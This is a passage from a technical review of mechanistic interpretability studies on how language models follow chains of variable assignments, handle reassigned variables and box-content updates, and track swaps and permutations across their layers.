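Accuracy falls gradually, so reach isn't a sharp cutoff. If a model resolves a share p of the programs and guesses on the rest, its choice accuracy with three chains is p + (1 − p)/3. By this formula, Qwen3-8B resolves about 75% of chains with three lines, 31% with four and 12% with five.

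Extra layers don't help much. OLMo-3-32B has twice as many layers as OLMo-3-7B but the same reach. Larger models within a family do somewhat better, with reach rising from 1.4 lines in Qwen3-0.6B to 3.6 in Qwen3-14B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters and 43 layers, reached 4.0 lines, but its accuracy was 42% at six lines and 38% at eight.

*Looped models* run the text through the same layers several times, which gives them more sequential steps without more weights. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and was trained to run them four times. With three chains, its reach was 0 lines after one loop, 1.6 after two, 2.3 after three, and 2.2 after both four and five. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, and its reach stayed between 1.4 and 1.6 lines with 8, 16 or 32 repeats.

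Misunderstanding the format doesn't explain the short reach. When the prompt included four solved programs, Ouro's exact accuracy on one-line chains rose from 3% to 100%, but its reach was still no more than 3.3 lines.

### An older benchmark with much higher scores

These results may seem to conflict with those from a well-known test called *variable tracking*. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as part of a benchmark for long texts. Assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through filler text, and the model must list all the variables that have the value 12345.

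Later scores on this task are often high. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, with ordinary attention, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.2 out of 100 on texts of 128K tokens and Mistral-7B scored 88.8 at 32K. In *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 95.2 at 64K tokens with an attention method that reads only selected blocks of the text. *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) reports scores of at least 99.8% on shorter texts of 4K and 8K tokens. Yet Jin and colleagues found a reach of only 1.8 lines for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

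The tasks differ in ways that explain much of this gap. *Expansion Span* (2024) gives RULER's default settings as one chain with four hops (length 5) and no distractor chain. Every variable in the text then belongs in the answer, so a model could list them all without following any reference. Hsieh and colleagues also score by recall, checking whether the right names are present. Even with a second chain, a model can write X1, look for a line that refers to X1, write X2, and so on. Because it writes out each intermediate result, it never has to follow more than one link at a time.

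The score also depends on details unrelated to following a chain. RULER starts the model's answer with a fixed prefix. In *RidgeFill* (2026), a model tested without this prefix scored zero because every answer reached the 30-token limit before getting to the requested content. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) reports 92.6 at 32K tokens for a new attention design and 3.2 for a standard one. Their averages over all thirteen RULER tasks were much closer, at 84.4 and 73.0. A score near zero could mean that a model lost the chain or didn't produce a usable list. RULER can reveal problems with long texts, but it doesn't measure how many links a model can cross before it writes anything.

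### What the unedited model computes

Jin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B works in three stages. At the program lines, the model passes on information about which chain each line belongs to. At the question, it follows one or two more references, and a late layer then copies the noun.

The evidence for the first stage comes mainly from a probe that uses a line's right-hand token to predict which root the line leads to. The probe can do this directly for the second line of a chain, from layer 9 for the third, and from layer 17 for the fourth. It can't do this for a fifth line, even in later layers. The researchers call this passing of chain identity from line to line a *relay*. Across the thirteen models, the relay stops at the third, fourth or fifth line.

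An intervention in Ouro suggests that the model also uses this information. Blocking attention from each program line to its parent line lowered accuracy on two-line chains by 18 points. If the model resolved the chain entirely at the question's tokens, the block would not have changed accuracy.

Interchange interventions on the references support the second stage. In five-line chains that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the effects of redirecting the last one or two references moved to the question, starting with the nearest reference. Another experiment blocked attention from the question to the lines containing references, but left the root lines visible. Blocking this attention in the layers where the effects move lowered accuracy on two-line chains from 99% to 76%. Accuracy was still 98% when the block came between those layers and the copying of the noun. The earlier block lowered accuracy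 further in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to 40% and 53%.

Evidence for the third stage comes from tracing the root value, which gave the late jump described earlier, near layer 32 of 36. The references have mostly had their effect by layer 24, so the model has selected a chain well before that jump.

This is the mixed procedure described at the beginning, in which the lines pass along a chain's identity but not its value. In the small model trained from scratch, the number itself moved from line to line. In lookback terms, the pretrained model passes a pointer along the chain and fetches the payload at the end. The experiments don't show whether this pointer encodes the order of the chain, the name of the root variable or something else.

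The stages also suggest why longer chains fail. In a five-line chain, the search from the question can follow one reference from line 5 to line 4, which already carries the chain's identity. In an eight-line chain, it gets from line 8 to line 7 and perhaps to line 6, so it stops before reaching a line to which the relay has carried that information. Together, the two stages might be expected to cover five or six lines, but the actual reach is only about three. Part of the explanation is that the information can count as "readable" even when many lines lack it. With two chains, a probe scores 75% accuracy if half of the lines contain the information and it guesses on the rest.

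More layers don't close this gap because the search takes about the same number of layers in every model. The researchers measured how many layers it takes for the effect of the reference on the queried variable's line to fall from 90% to 10% at its source. This averaged 7.1 layers and ranged from 5.4 to 10.2 across models with 16 to 64 layers. The extra layers in deeper models came before and after this interval and didn't lengthen it. The interval lengths for individual models are less certain, because a different tracing setup shifted some of them by up to four layers.

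### A small edit at one layer

To find out whether the remaining layers could do more, Jin and colleagues used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a common method for adapting a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction beside them. It usually corrects a weight matrix, but here it changes the residual stream as it enters one layer:

new state = s · h + B(Ah)

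In Qwen3-8B, h has 4,096 numbers. The matrix A reduces them to eight, B expands those eight back to 4,096, and s is a single number close to 1. The edit therefore has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 trained parameters, less than 0.01% of the model. It treats every token separately, so only the original attention heads can carry information from one line to another.

The researchers placed the edit at the input to layer 14 and trained it for 1,200 steps on programs with two chains of up to 20 lines, in level order. They also penalised changes to the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. The model's perplexity on such text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose only from 10.14 to 10.148.

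On chains of 24 lines, exact accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99.0%. Another comparison used new programs and included the same edit at layer 26:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | 8 lines | 16 lines | 24 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% |
| Edit at layer 14 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| Edit at layer 26 | 49.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |

The last row helps explain the rise from 15.5% to 99%. A model that always picked one of the two root nouns at random would be right half of the time. The unedited model does worse because it often gives some other token its highest score. The edit at layer 26 fixes this and does little else, so a good part of the rise comes from learning what kind of answer to give. The rest, from about 50% to 99%, comes from following the chain.

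A second edit, trained on chains of up to 40 lines, had a reach of 50. These results are for two chains in level order, where a line's parent is never more than three lines above it. With interleaved chains, the first edit was 76.5% accurate at 24 lines. With three chains in level order, it was 58.0% accurate at 16 lines, compared with 8.0% for the unedited model.

The edit can transfer to notations it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained another version on code-style programs with three chains of up to five lines, then tested it on five-line chains in other formats. Exact accuracy rose from 41% to 99% for JavaScript assignments and from 0% to 94% for English sentences.

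### The relay

With the edit, the same probe finds that chain identity travels much further down the program. In chains of sixteen lines, Qwen3-8B makes this progress:

| After layer | Last readable line, unedited | Last readable line, edited | Lines up the chain that attention reaches, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 17 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 19 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
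| 21 | 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 22 | 4 | 16 | 7 |

The last column comes from the attention weights. For each layer, the researchers measured how much more a line attends to earlier lines of its own chain than to the corresponding lines of the other chain. In the unedited model, only attention to the parent line clearly separates the chains. In the edited model, attention heads reach lines further up as the relay advances, and in any one layer the relay never advances further than attention reaches. In layer 21, for example, line 13 can read the chain's identity directly from line 9, because attention now covers up to six lines.

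The edited model seems to find a line six steps up the chain by collecting variable names. Each line receives names from further and further up through its parent line, and a head can then search for one of them. In layers 17 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, a probe could identify the names defined three to seven lines up the chain, with the nearest appearing first. Its accuracy was between 41% and 14%, compared with 3% for guessing. In Ouro, blocking attention to parent lines in the second loop reduced the probe's accuracy for names four lines up from 29% to 18%.

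This resembles pointer doubling, but the distance grows by only one or two lines at a time instead of doubling. The heads also spread their attention over several earlier lines, while pointer doubling needs a single target.

Jin and colleagues tested the relay by cutting attention from each line to its parent. Doing this in layers 14 to 22 reduced choice accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines to 53%, 48% and 55%, which is about chance. Cutting attention to the other chain's lines at the same level instead left accuracy at 99%, 93% and 90%. Cutting attention to parent lines only in layers 23 to 29, after the relay had finished, left accuracy between 98% and 100%. A shortcut based on position or on the nouns would still have worked after the first cut, so the edited model depends on the actual links in the layers where the relay runs.

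Reads from further up the chain also matter, but less than reads from the parent line. On interleaved chains of sixteen lines, removing ten heads that read parent lines lowered accuracy from 89% to 53%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it to 83%. Removing eight heads that read further up the chain lowered accuracy to 65%, compared with 90% after removing eight random heads.

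Interchange interventions show the same progress as the probe. When a reference on the second line was redirected, the effect appeared at later and later lines, and only then at the question, which held half of the effect from layer 25. The edit also acts mainly through the program lines. Restricting it to those lines worked as well as applying it to every token, while restricting it to the question added only two to four lines.

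### Why the edit has to come early

The edit's position matters as much as size. Qwen3-8B had a reach of 20.5 lines with the edit at the input to layer 20, but only 5.2 lines with an edit trained the same way at layer 21. A second pair of training runs gave 21.8 and 6.5 lines.

At layer 20, the relay starts late, but attention still reaches three to five lines up by layer 24. At layer 21, attention stays close to the parent line and no relay starts. Yet layers after 20 can continue a relay that began earlier, since much of the progress in the table happens in layers 21 and 22. The later layers evidently depend on something that earlier layers have prepared, perhaps the collected names, though the researchers didn't identify it.

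Other models have a similar limit, between layers 12 and 15 in OLMo-3-7B and between layers 13 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Jin and colleagues tried to predict it from the unedited model, using the layer at which redirected references lose half their effect at their own lines. They registered this prediction before obtaining results for four more models. The prediction was close enough by their criterion in three of them, but missed the limit in OLMo-3-32B by about five layers. Across all nine models, placing the limit at 48% of the depth worked equally well, although they chose that percentage after seeing the results.

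An early edit also helps with questions in ordinary language. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the researchers trained separate edits at different layers of Qwen3-8B. The unedited model answered 52.9% correctly. An edit at layer 6 raised this to 64.3%, while one at layer 30 gave 51.3%. They didn't trace a relay in this task, so the result supports the idea that early layers matter but doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work.

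### Running the layers again

If the middle layers do the work, repeating them should extend the chain. Loops alone had done little for Ouro, but with an edit at layer 6 they made a large difference. The table gives Ouro-1.4B's reach with two chains, measured by choice accuracy:

| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
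| The same vector added at every token | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Edit in every loop | 7.1 | 17.0 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
| Edit in the first loop only | 9.5 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Edit in every loop, trained on up to 40 lines | 7.4 | 24.6 | 60.0 | 145.5 | at least 160 |

After eight loops, the last version still answered 87% of 160-line programs correctly, on chains four times as long as any in its training. A second training run of this version was somewhat weaker, with a reach of 52 after four loops, compared with 60 for the first. The gains also don't continue indefinitely, as the first run's reach fell to 20 after twelve loops.

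The relay advances almost entirely in layers 7 to 15 of each loop, so an edit used only in the last loop works at layer 6, with a reach of 21.6 after four loops, but not at layer 20, where the reach is 2.6. The layer 20 edit does work when it is used in every loop, but with a delay, because the middle layers that follow it are in the next loop.

Repeating layers can help an ordinary model too. Sending Qwen3-8B's states back through layers 14 to 22, with an edit trained for this purpose, raised exact accuracy on 64-line chains from 34% with the usual single pass to 66% with one repetition and 92% with two.

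### Was the ability already there?

Jin and colleagues conclude that the model learned the necessary computation in pretraining and that the edit makes it accessible. Training on thousands of chains may instead have taught the model a new skill, even if this needed few parameters.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the looped model, Ouro. When only the first loop is edited, the second and third loops run on the original weights, yet they extend the chain from a few lines to more than twenty. The original layers can therefore continue a relay once it has started. The version with a fixed vector adds the same 2,048 numbers at every token, whatever the program contains, so it can't compute anything about a chain. It still nearly triples Ouro's reach after four loops.

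Earlier checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B give a different kind of evidence. The researchers trained the same edit, at layer 6, on versions of the model saved during pretraining:

| Tokens seen in pretraining | Reach with the edit |
|---|---|
| 21 billion | about 1.5 |
| 84 billion | 10.2 |
| 336 billion | 23.7 |

Without an edit, every version of the model had a reach below two lines. With its edit, the earliest version found a noun on the queried variable's own line in 99% of cases but answered only 58.5% of two-line chains correctly, so the same training could not teach the model to follow a link at that stage. The edit's effect depends on something that pretraining adds between 21 and 84 billion tokens, which an ordinary test of the unedited model would not detect.

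Pretraining may have produced only flexible parts that a short training run can combine, so this doesn't prove that the later versions already contained a finished relay. The best position for the edit also changes during pretraining. An edit at layer 12 gave a reach of only 8.2 after 336 billion tokens, compared with 21.5 in the final model. The earliest version might therefore have done better with an edit at another layer.

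The behaviour of individual heads fits this more cautious reading. In unedited Ouro, the heads that make the long reads after the edit attend no further than the parent line. The edit changes the input to these heads, and they then make long reads on these programs with their original weights. The relay is latent in the sense that the original layers can run it when they receive suitable input. None of the experiments shows that an unedited model ever runs a long relay on ordinary text.

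Zhao and Du found independent evidence that pretrained models have heads for following a single link. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to restore a variable name hidden at one use in real Python and JavaScript code. They then disabled the eight heads that attended most strongly from a variable's use to its definition. On Python, Qwen's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.3%, compared with 88.2% after they disabled eight random heads. Llama's fell from 33.5% to 26.5%, compared with 29.5% with random heads disabled. The effects are small but go in the same direction in both models and both languages.

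The attention maps for Pythia-1.4B described earlier are weaker evidence. In chains such as a = 42; b = a; c = b, the target for b was the name a rather than the number, so the test covers only one link. Zhao and Du chose a head that attended strongly to the right earlier element at the end of training (step 143,000) and examined the same head at steps 1,000 and 20,000. The final map was therefore likely to show the pattern, and the useful evidence is how the pattern develops during training. It appears later and is weaker in code, which Zhao and Du attribute partly to the smaller amount of code in Pythia's training data.

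Jin and colleagues' caveats limit their claims about the mechanism more than their finding that pretrained models follow only short chains. Their detailed traces mainly cover Qwen3-8B and Ouro-1.4B, they trained separate edits for different kinds of task, and they note that their interventions narrow down the algorithm without fully determining it. The programs are synthetic, and the results on the longest chains in looped models use level order and an edit in every loop.

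The study is a preprint dated 30 September 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The closest related work, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, examines how pretrained models use their layers on family stories with different numbers of relationship steps, so it doesn't test the relay or the edit. The short reach should be easy to check, because doing so requires only public models and simple programs. The most useful check of the relay would be to repeat the cuts to parent-line attention in other edited models with three or more interleaved chains, because with only two, a model can also identify a line's chain by ruling out the other one. Jin and colleagues saw signs of this in Ouro, where their tests with three chains confirmed that the useful attention goes to a line's own chain, but they don't report the same control for Qwen3-8B.

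## What happens when a value or location changes after it was first stated?

Copying a value early and following a reference later can give different answers once a program assigns a variable a second time:

```
a = 5
b = a
a = 7
b?
```

In Python and most other programming languages, b is 5. The line b = a gives b the value a has at that moment, and the later change to a doesn't affect it. In a spreadsheet, where b would keep referring to a, b would be 7.

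A transformer can't put the 7 on the line b = a, because the 7 comes later in the text. If the model copies the 5 to that line while reading, it should answer 5. If it stores only the name a and looks for that name when the question arrives, it finds two lines and could answer 7. A late lookup doesn't have to go wrong, though. When the model reads b = a, only one line defines a, so it could store a pointer to that particular line and still find the 5 later. Asking about both variables narrows down the possibilities:

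| What the line b = a holds | Answer to "b?" | Answer to "a?" |
|---|---|---|
| the number 5 | 5 | 7 |
| a pointer to the line a = 5 | 5 | 7 |
| the name a, which the model matches with the latest line for a | 7 | 7 |
| the name a, which the model matches with the first line for a | 5 | 5 |

A model that always uses the first line that assigns a gets b right by accident, so only asking for a reveals the mistake. To test whether the model stores a number or a pointer to the line a = 5, one could change the 5 to 8 and swap in the state at the line b = a, as in the earlier test for forward copying.

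No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when a variable is reassigned after being copied to another. The example programs in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) contain chains of copies but never reassign a variable. Other tests reassign a variable without first copying it to another.

### Old values compete with the current one

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *When Context Changes*. They reassigned one variable repeatedly and asked for its current value, adding unrelated lines to keep the prompts equally long. Qwen2.5-7B made almost no errors when the variable had only one value, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the right variable. The researchers call this *stale binding*.

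Larger models can handle more old values before they start making errors. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters still made errors with 64 old values, although they correctly answered every prompt of the same length that had no updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with an old value in 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

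The models still represented the current value when they made these errors. In dialogues about changing preferences, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final-layer state at the answer position. When the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. With shuffled labels, this probability was at most 6.4%.

Qwen's errors come largely from the old lines, which still match the question. The researchers took 120 prompts that Qwen had answered wrongly and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, so that only the current line matched. Qwen then answered correctly. Inserting the old lines' attention keys from these successful runs into the failed runs closed 49% of the gap between the scores of the current and old values. Inserting the current line's key widened it by 21%. In lookback terms, several addresses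 match the same pointer, and a new assignment doesn't erase the earlier addresses.

A one-layer model in the same study shows how old lines can together get more attention than the current one. Suppose the current line's attention score is 1 higher than that of each of four old lines. Its weight is then e, or about 2.72, against a combined weight of 4, so the old lines get about 60% of the attention. This explains errors if the model picks each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the model always picks the strongest candidate, it still gives the current value unless something else raises an old value above it. Repeating an old value can do this. When a dialogue mentioned the latest old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen gave an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of cases.

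Choosing the last of several matching lines is also difficult in theory. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of two main obstacles to solving problems longer than those in training. Their solution is to record both the old and the new value at every change. If a starts at 5 and the text records 5→7, 7→5 and 5→7, there are two changes to 7 and one away from it, so a must be 7. The model can count these changes without knowing their order. Kraus and colleagues found that comments recording the changes also helped pretrained models find a variable's final value.

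### Boxes whose contents change

An update doesn't always replace what came before. A box can receive a second object and keep the first. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts of this kind to find out when pretrained models process changes. A shortened example could read:

The lamp is in Box 0, the coin is in Box 1, the rope and the cup are in Box 2. Put the key into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

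The correct continuation lists the coin, the key and the lamp. The actual texts have seven boxes, up to twelve operations and 100 possible objects. PUT adds an object that the text has not mentioned before, REMOVE takes an object out of a box, and MOVE transfers an object from one box to another.

The study covers Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-70B and CodeLlama-13B, with most of the detailed analysis on CodeLlama-13B, which did poorly on the full task. With no worked examples in the prompt, and excluding texts where the queried box was empty, CodeLlama-13B listed exactly the right objects in 12.6% of texts with one operation on that box and 28.5% of texts with two. Llama-3.1-70B did much better when the prompt contained two worked examples, scoring 91.3% with one operation and 57.3% with seven. Most of the experiments on model internals used no worked examples, and many kept only texts where the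 first object the model named was correct.

### A record of every box, or only the one in the question?

If a model updates a record of every box's contents as it processes the text, that record should be complete by the end. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record by training probes at the last token, the word "the" before the answer. A *global* probe predicted which of the seven boxes held a given object, or that none did. A *local* probe predicted only whether the object was in the queried box. The scores count only objects that the text mentions, because unmentioned objects are trivial to classify as absent.

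In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes scored below 0.3 in every layer, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. Part of this gap comes from the tasks themselves, since guessing scores about 0.12 on the global task and 0.5 on the local one. Even so, the last token clearly holds much more information about the queried box than about the others. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The model could also spread the record across the text, storing each box's contents where that box was last mentioned. To check this, the researchers trained probes at the box number in each operation. For CodeLlama-13B, these probes were 88% accurate, but a probe can score well by predicting "absent" almost every time. The probes detected only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and 13% of the objects they labeled present were there. The local probes at the last token detected 63%, and 57% of the objects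 they labeled present were there.

This check has a weakness, because the researchers trained the mid-text probes only on the final layer. The model never uses an earlier token's final-layer output when it processes later tokens, so any record it uses would have to be in an earlier layer. However, another result supports their view. Probes trained to find earlier operations at later box numbers had an accuracy close to chance.

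Tang and colleagues found no evidence that the model applies the changes one after another once it reaches the question. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But probes for the earlier contents were less accurate and did best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents. From this and the missing global record, they conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel at the last token.

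### Adding an object

For PUT, the model uses much the same lookback as for an object in the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced four groups of attention heads that work one after another:

1. At the box number in the description or operation, heads collect the position of the object in that phrase.
2. At the same box number in the question, heads find the earlier mention and fetch this position.
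3. At the last token, heads read the position from the box number in the question.
4. Other heads at the last token use it to find the object and raise its score.

The researchers traced one set of heads for described objects and another for added ones. The two sets shared many heads in the last two steps but few in the first two. But the first-step heads for one kind of object could largely replace those for the other, so both groups seem to do the same job in different places.

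The model's position codes also take the same form for described and added objects. The researchers found a small subspace at the last token that carried the position of described objects. Swapping it between two texts redirected the model to other described objects, and worked just as well for added objects. A subspace trained on added objects also worked for both kinds.

PUT therefore adds another address for the box without needing to change the old one. This works for boxes because a box can hold both objects. If a model handled a = 7 the same way, both 5 and 7 would remain available under the name a, and the model would need another mechanism to choose the newer value. This is consistent with the stale bindings in reassigned variables, although nobody has compared the two mechanisms directly.

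### Removing an object

To remove an object, the model has to stop a binding from producing an answer. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of objects in the same text with and without a REMOVE sentence. In CodeLlama-13B, the sentence raised the scores of most objects but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, but by less, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question didn't ask about.

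The researchers then trained probes to tell whether an object had never been in a box, was in it now, or had left it. The probes worked at both the object and the box number in the REMOVE sentence, which suggests that the model marks the removal in both places. The researchers called this mark a "remove tag" and erased it from one place at a time. Erasing it at the object in early layers brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect.

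The model thus has information about which box lost the object but doesn't use it, at least not enough to change the answer. Instead, it uses a tag on the object that doesn't depend on the box. This rarely causes errors in the original texts because each object exists only once, so if someone removes the cup from Box 2, no other box contains it.

MOVE combines the two mechanisms by adding a remove tag to the object and a new binding at the box that receives it. A tag that suppressed the object everywhere would also suppress it in its new box. The new binding must therefore sometimes outweigh the tag, but the experiments don't show how.

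### Three failures that follow from the tag

If removal ignores the box, the model should fail when the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases:

- A text removes the hat from Box 0 although the hat is in Box 3, then asks about Box 3.
- Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes only one of the pills before asking about the other box.
- A text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it into Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

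The table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object. The researchers tried to repair these errors by erasing the remove tag in a single layer. The last two columns give the success rate in the best layer.

| Case | Object missing, CodeLlama-13B | Object missing, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box without the object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
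| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put elsewhere | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The predictions hold well for the 13B model. The researchers derived them from the internal analysis, so the failures are stronger evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the errors. However, the tag may not explain every missing object. CodeLlama-13B often lists only some of a box's contents even in ordinary texts, so isolating the tag's effect would require subtracting the rate at which the model omits the object anyway. In the hat example, a reader might also assume that the writer named the wrong box and that the hat really is gone.

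The larger model almost never makes the third kind of error, so a tag that always suppresses the object can't be the whole explanation for that model. The 50% repair rate in that row means little because it is based on only about three errors (1% of 300 texts).

For the 13B model, the low repair rate is more informative. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also order the removal and the return correctly, which erasing a tag can't do. In the peach example, though, a model that kept track of boxes wouldn't need the order. The peach is removed from Box 1 and returned to Box 0, so the model would only need to ignore the removal. It would need the order if the peach returned to the box it came from, or if it had no usable record of which box lost the peach.

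### When two boxes exchange their contents

PUT and REMOVE name the object they affect, but a swap names only the boxes. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and their contents are then swapped. To find what is in R, the model has to go from R to S and from S to the sock. This is closer to an assignment such as b = a, which also names another place to look instead of the value.

Oh and Demberg compared two ways to handle this. The model could rewrite the contents of both boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when the question asks about a box. If the pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the second procedure changes the ID that the model looks for:

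ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

A question about R starts with ID 0, becomes a search for ID 1 and finds the sock in its original sentence.

The results mostly support this late change. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its original sentence to the answer in later layers, without first passing through a new record for Box R. Information about the boxes took a longer route, from the swap sentence to the question. Inserting a state at the final colon changed the answers about all the boxes, while inserting one at the full stop after the swap had a smaller effect, on only one box. This comparison somewhat favours the colon, because all the information that determines the answer has to pass through it.

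A group of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads was enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random groups of the same size. Oh and Demberg also shifted the binding ID in the queries or keys of the heads that select the answer's address. Shifting the query raised the ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the correct pair about fourteenfold, and shifting the keys raised it about eightfold. Shifting both eliminated the effect, as expected if the heads match the binding ID in the query to the one in the keys. The evidence for matching was weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In two Llama models, shifting the keys had most of the effect, and shifting both did not cancel it.

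Oh and Demberg describe their result as agreeing with that of Tang and colleagues, and the two do agree about timing. In both studies, the model keeps the original information and works out the current state mainly after the question appears. The studies differ in what the model does next. For PUT, it can find every relevant object independently, but for a swap it has to change the pointer before using it.

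One swap is also an easy case because the model can't undo swaps in the wrong order. Suppose the text swaps the contents of R and S, then those of S and T, and asks about T. The model has to undo the later swap first, going from T to S, and then the earlier one, going from S to R, which originally held the rabbit. In the opposite order, the earlier swap leaves T unchanged and the later one leads to S, which originally held the sock. Oh and Demberg added an irrelevant second swap in one test but left tests with several relevant swaps for future work.

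Long sequences of such exchanges remain difficult even for recent models that can reason in writing. Guo and colleagues tested such models on logs of 2,048 operations, including handoffs that move parcels between storage slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with another nine responses cut off by the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. These results show that the task is hard but don't explain how a model resolves a change in a single pass through its layers.

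### Models trained to give the state after every change

Training can produce a different procedure. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track the order of three or five objects through sequences of 100 rearrangements, giving the full arrangement after each one. Each rearrangement, or *permutation*, is written as a single item such as 42315, which swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others in place. Most experiments started from the pretrained Pythia-160M.

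These models do compute a running state, though not one step at a time, and they use one of two related methods. In the *associative* method, each layer combines neighbouring groups of changes. After the first layer, a position holds the combined effect of the last two changes, and after the second, that of the last four. The number doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 changes. The procedure resembles pointer doubling, and it works because the model can combine changes without using the contents of the boxes. For example, swapping R with S and then S with T always puts what was in S into R, what was in T into S, and what was in R into T.

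The other method first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. It then combines the changes in a similar way to find the right one. Models that used this method generally did worse on long sequences. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative method, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the even-or-odd method.

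To identify the models' methods, Li and colleagues altered the first item in a sequence, then restored the original internal states for the beginning of the sequence at one layer. The length they had to restore to recover the original answer grew roughly exponentially with the layer's depth. Using probes, they could also recover the correct arrangement for exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. They found no sign that the models processed the changes one by one.

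The box study searched earlier layers for earlier contents. That search would detect a model that applies changes one at a time, but it would probably miss the associative method, in which the last position holds the combined effect of the last two, four or eight changes rather than the full state after an earlier change. The layer results therefore don't rule out that the model groups changes in some way at the last token. The stronger evidence against a running state is that the researchers couldn't find one at the operations themselves.

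### Why the results differ

Tang and colleagues suspect the main reason is that their texts name the objects. "Put the key into Box 1" contains both the box and the answer, so the model can collect every object it finds with Box 1 after it reaches the question. A permutation such as 42315 contains only places, so the model has to combine it with all the earlier ones to work out what is in the fourth place. A swap between two named boxes falls between these cases, because the model has to find the original contents but follow only one change.

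The training objective may matter as much. Li and colleagues trained their model to give the correct arrangement after every change, so it needed the current state at every step. Predicting the next word of ordinary text rarely requires knowing what is in all seven boxes. The permutation task also has far fewer possible states. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, and the model gives each as a single token. Seven boxes with up to three objects each allow far more combinations than a model could usefully keep ready for one possible question.

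How well the models perform could matter too. The trained models were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, but CodeLlama-13B often failed to list a box's contents correctly. A shortcut in a model that struggles with the task may not show how a more capable model solves it. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar probe results, but it too was probed without the worked examples that greatly improved its answers.

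High accuracy alone wouldn't show that a model keeps a running record of where things are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested models and people on short, natural stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. Models with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right about where an object ended up, while human accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complex ones people were given. The study didn't examine the models' internal workings. Because the question names the object, a model could look for the last place mentioned with it, without having updated every location as the story went on.

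To separate the effect of the task from the effect of training, researchers could train two copies of the same pretrained model on box texts with several swaps. One copy would answer a single question at the end, and the other would give the contents of every box after each swap. If only the second copy developed a running state, the training objective would explain the difference. If both did, the need to combine changes would be the more likely cause.

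## How is retrieval combined with arithmetic when a link carries an operation?

In a chain of plain assignments, every variable has the same value, so a model can copy the root value unchanged. This no longer works once the links contain calculations:

```
a = 5
b = a + 3
c = b + 4
c?
```

The answer, 12, appears nowhere in the program. A model can *compute at the link*, working out 8 on the line for b and then adding 4 on the line for c. It can also *carry the operands*, collecting 5, 3 and 4 and adding them only at the question.

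Computing at the link takes one calculation per link, and each calculation needs the previous result. If the model carries the operands instead, a single addition at the end may be enough, but the model has to determine which numbers belong to the chain and whether to add or subtract each one. It could also combine the operations from several links before the value of a is available, since adding 3 and then 4 is the same as adding 7. The models trained on permutations combined changes in a similar way.

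### Fetching two numbers and adding them

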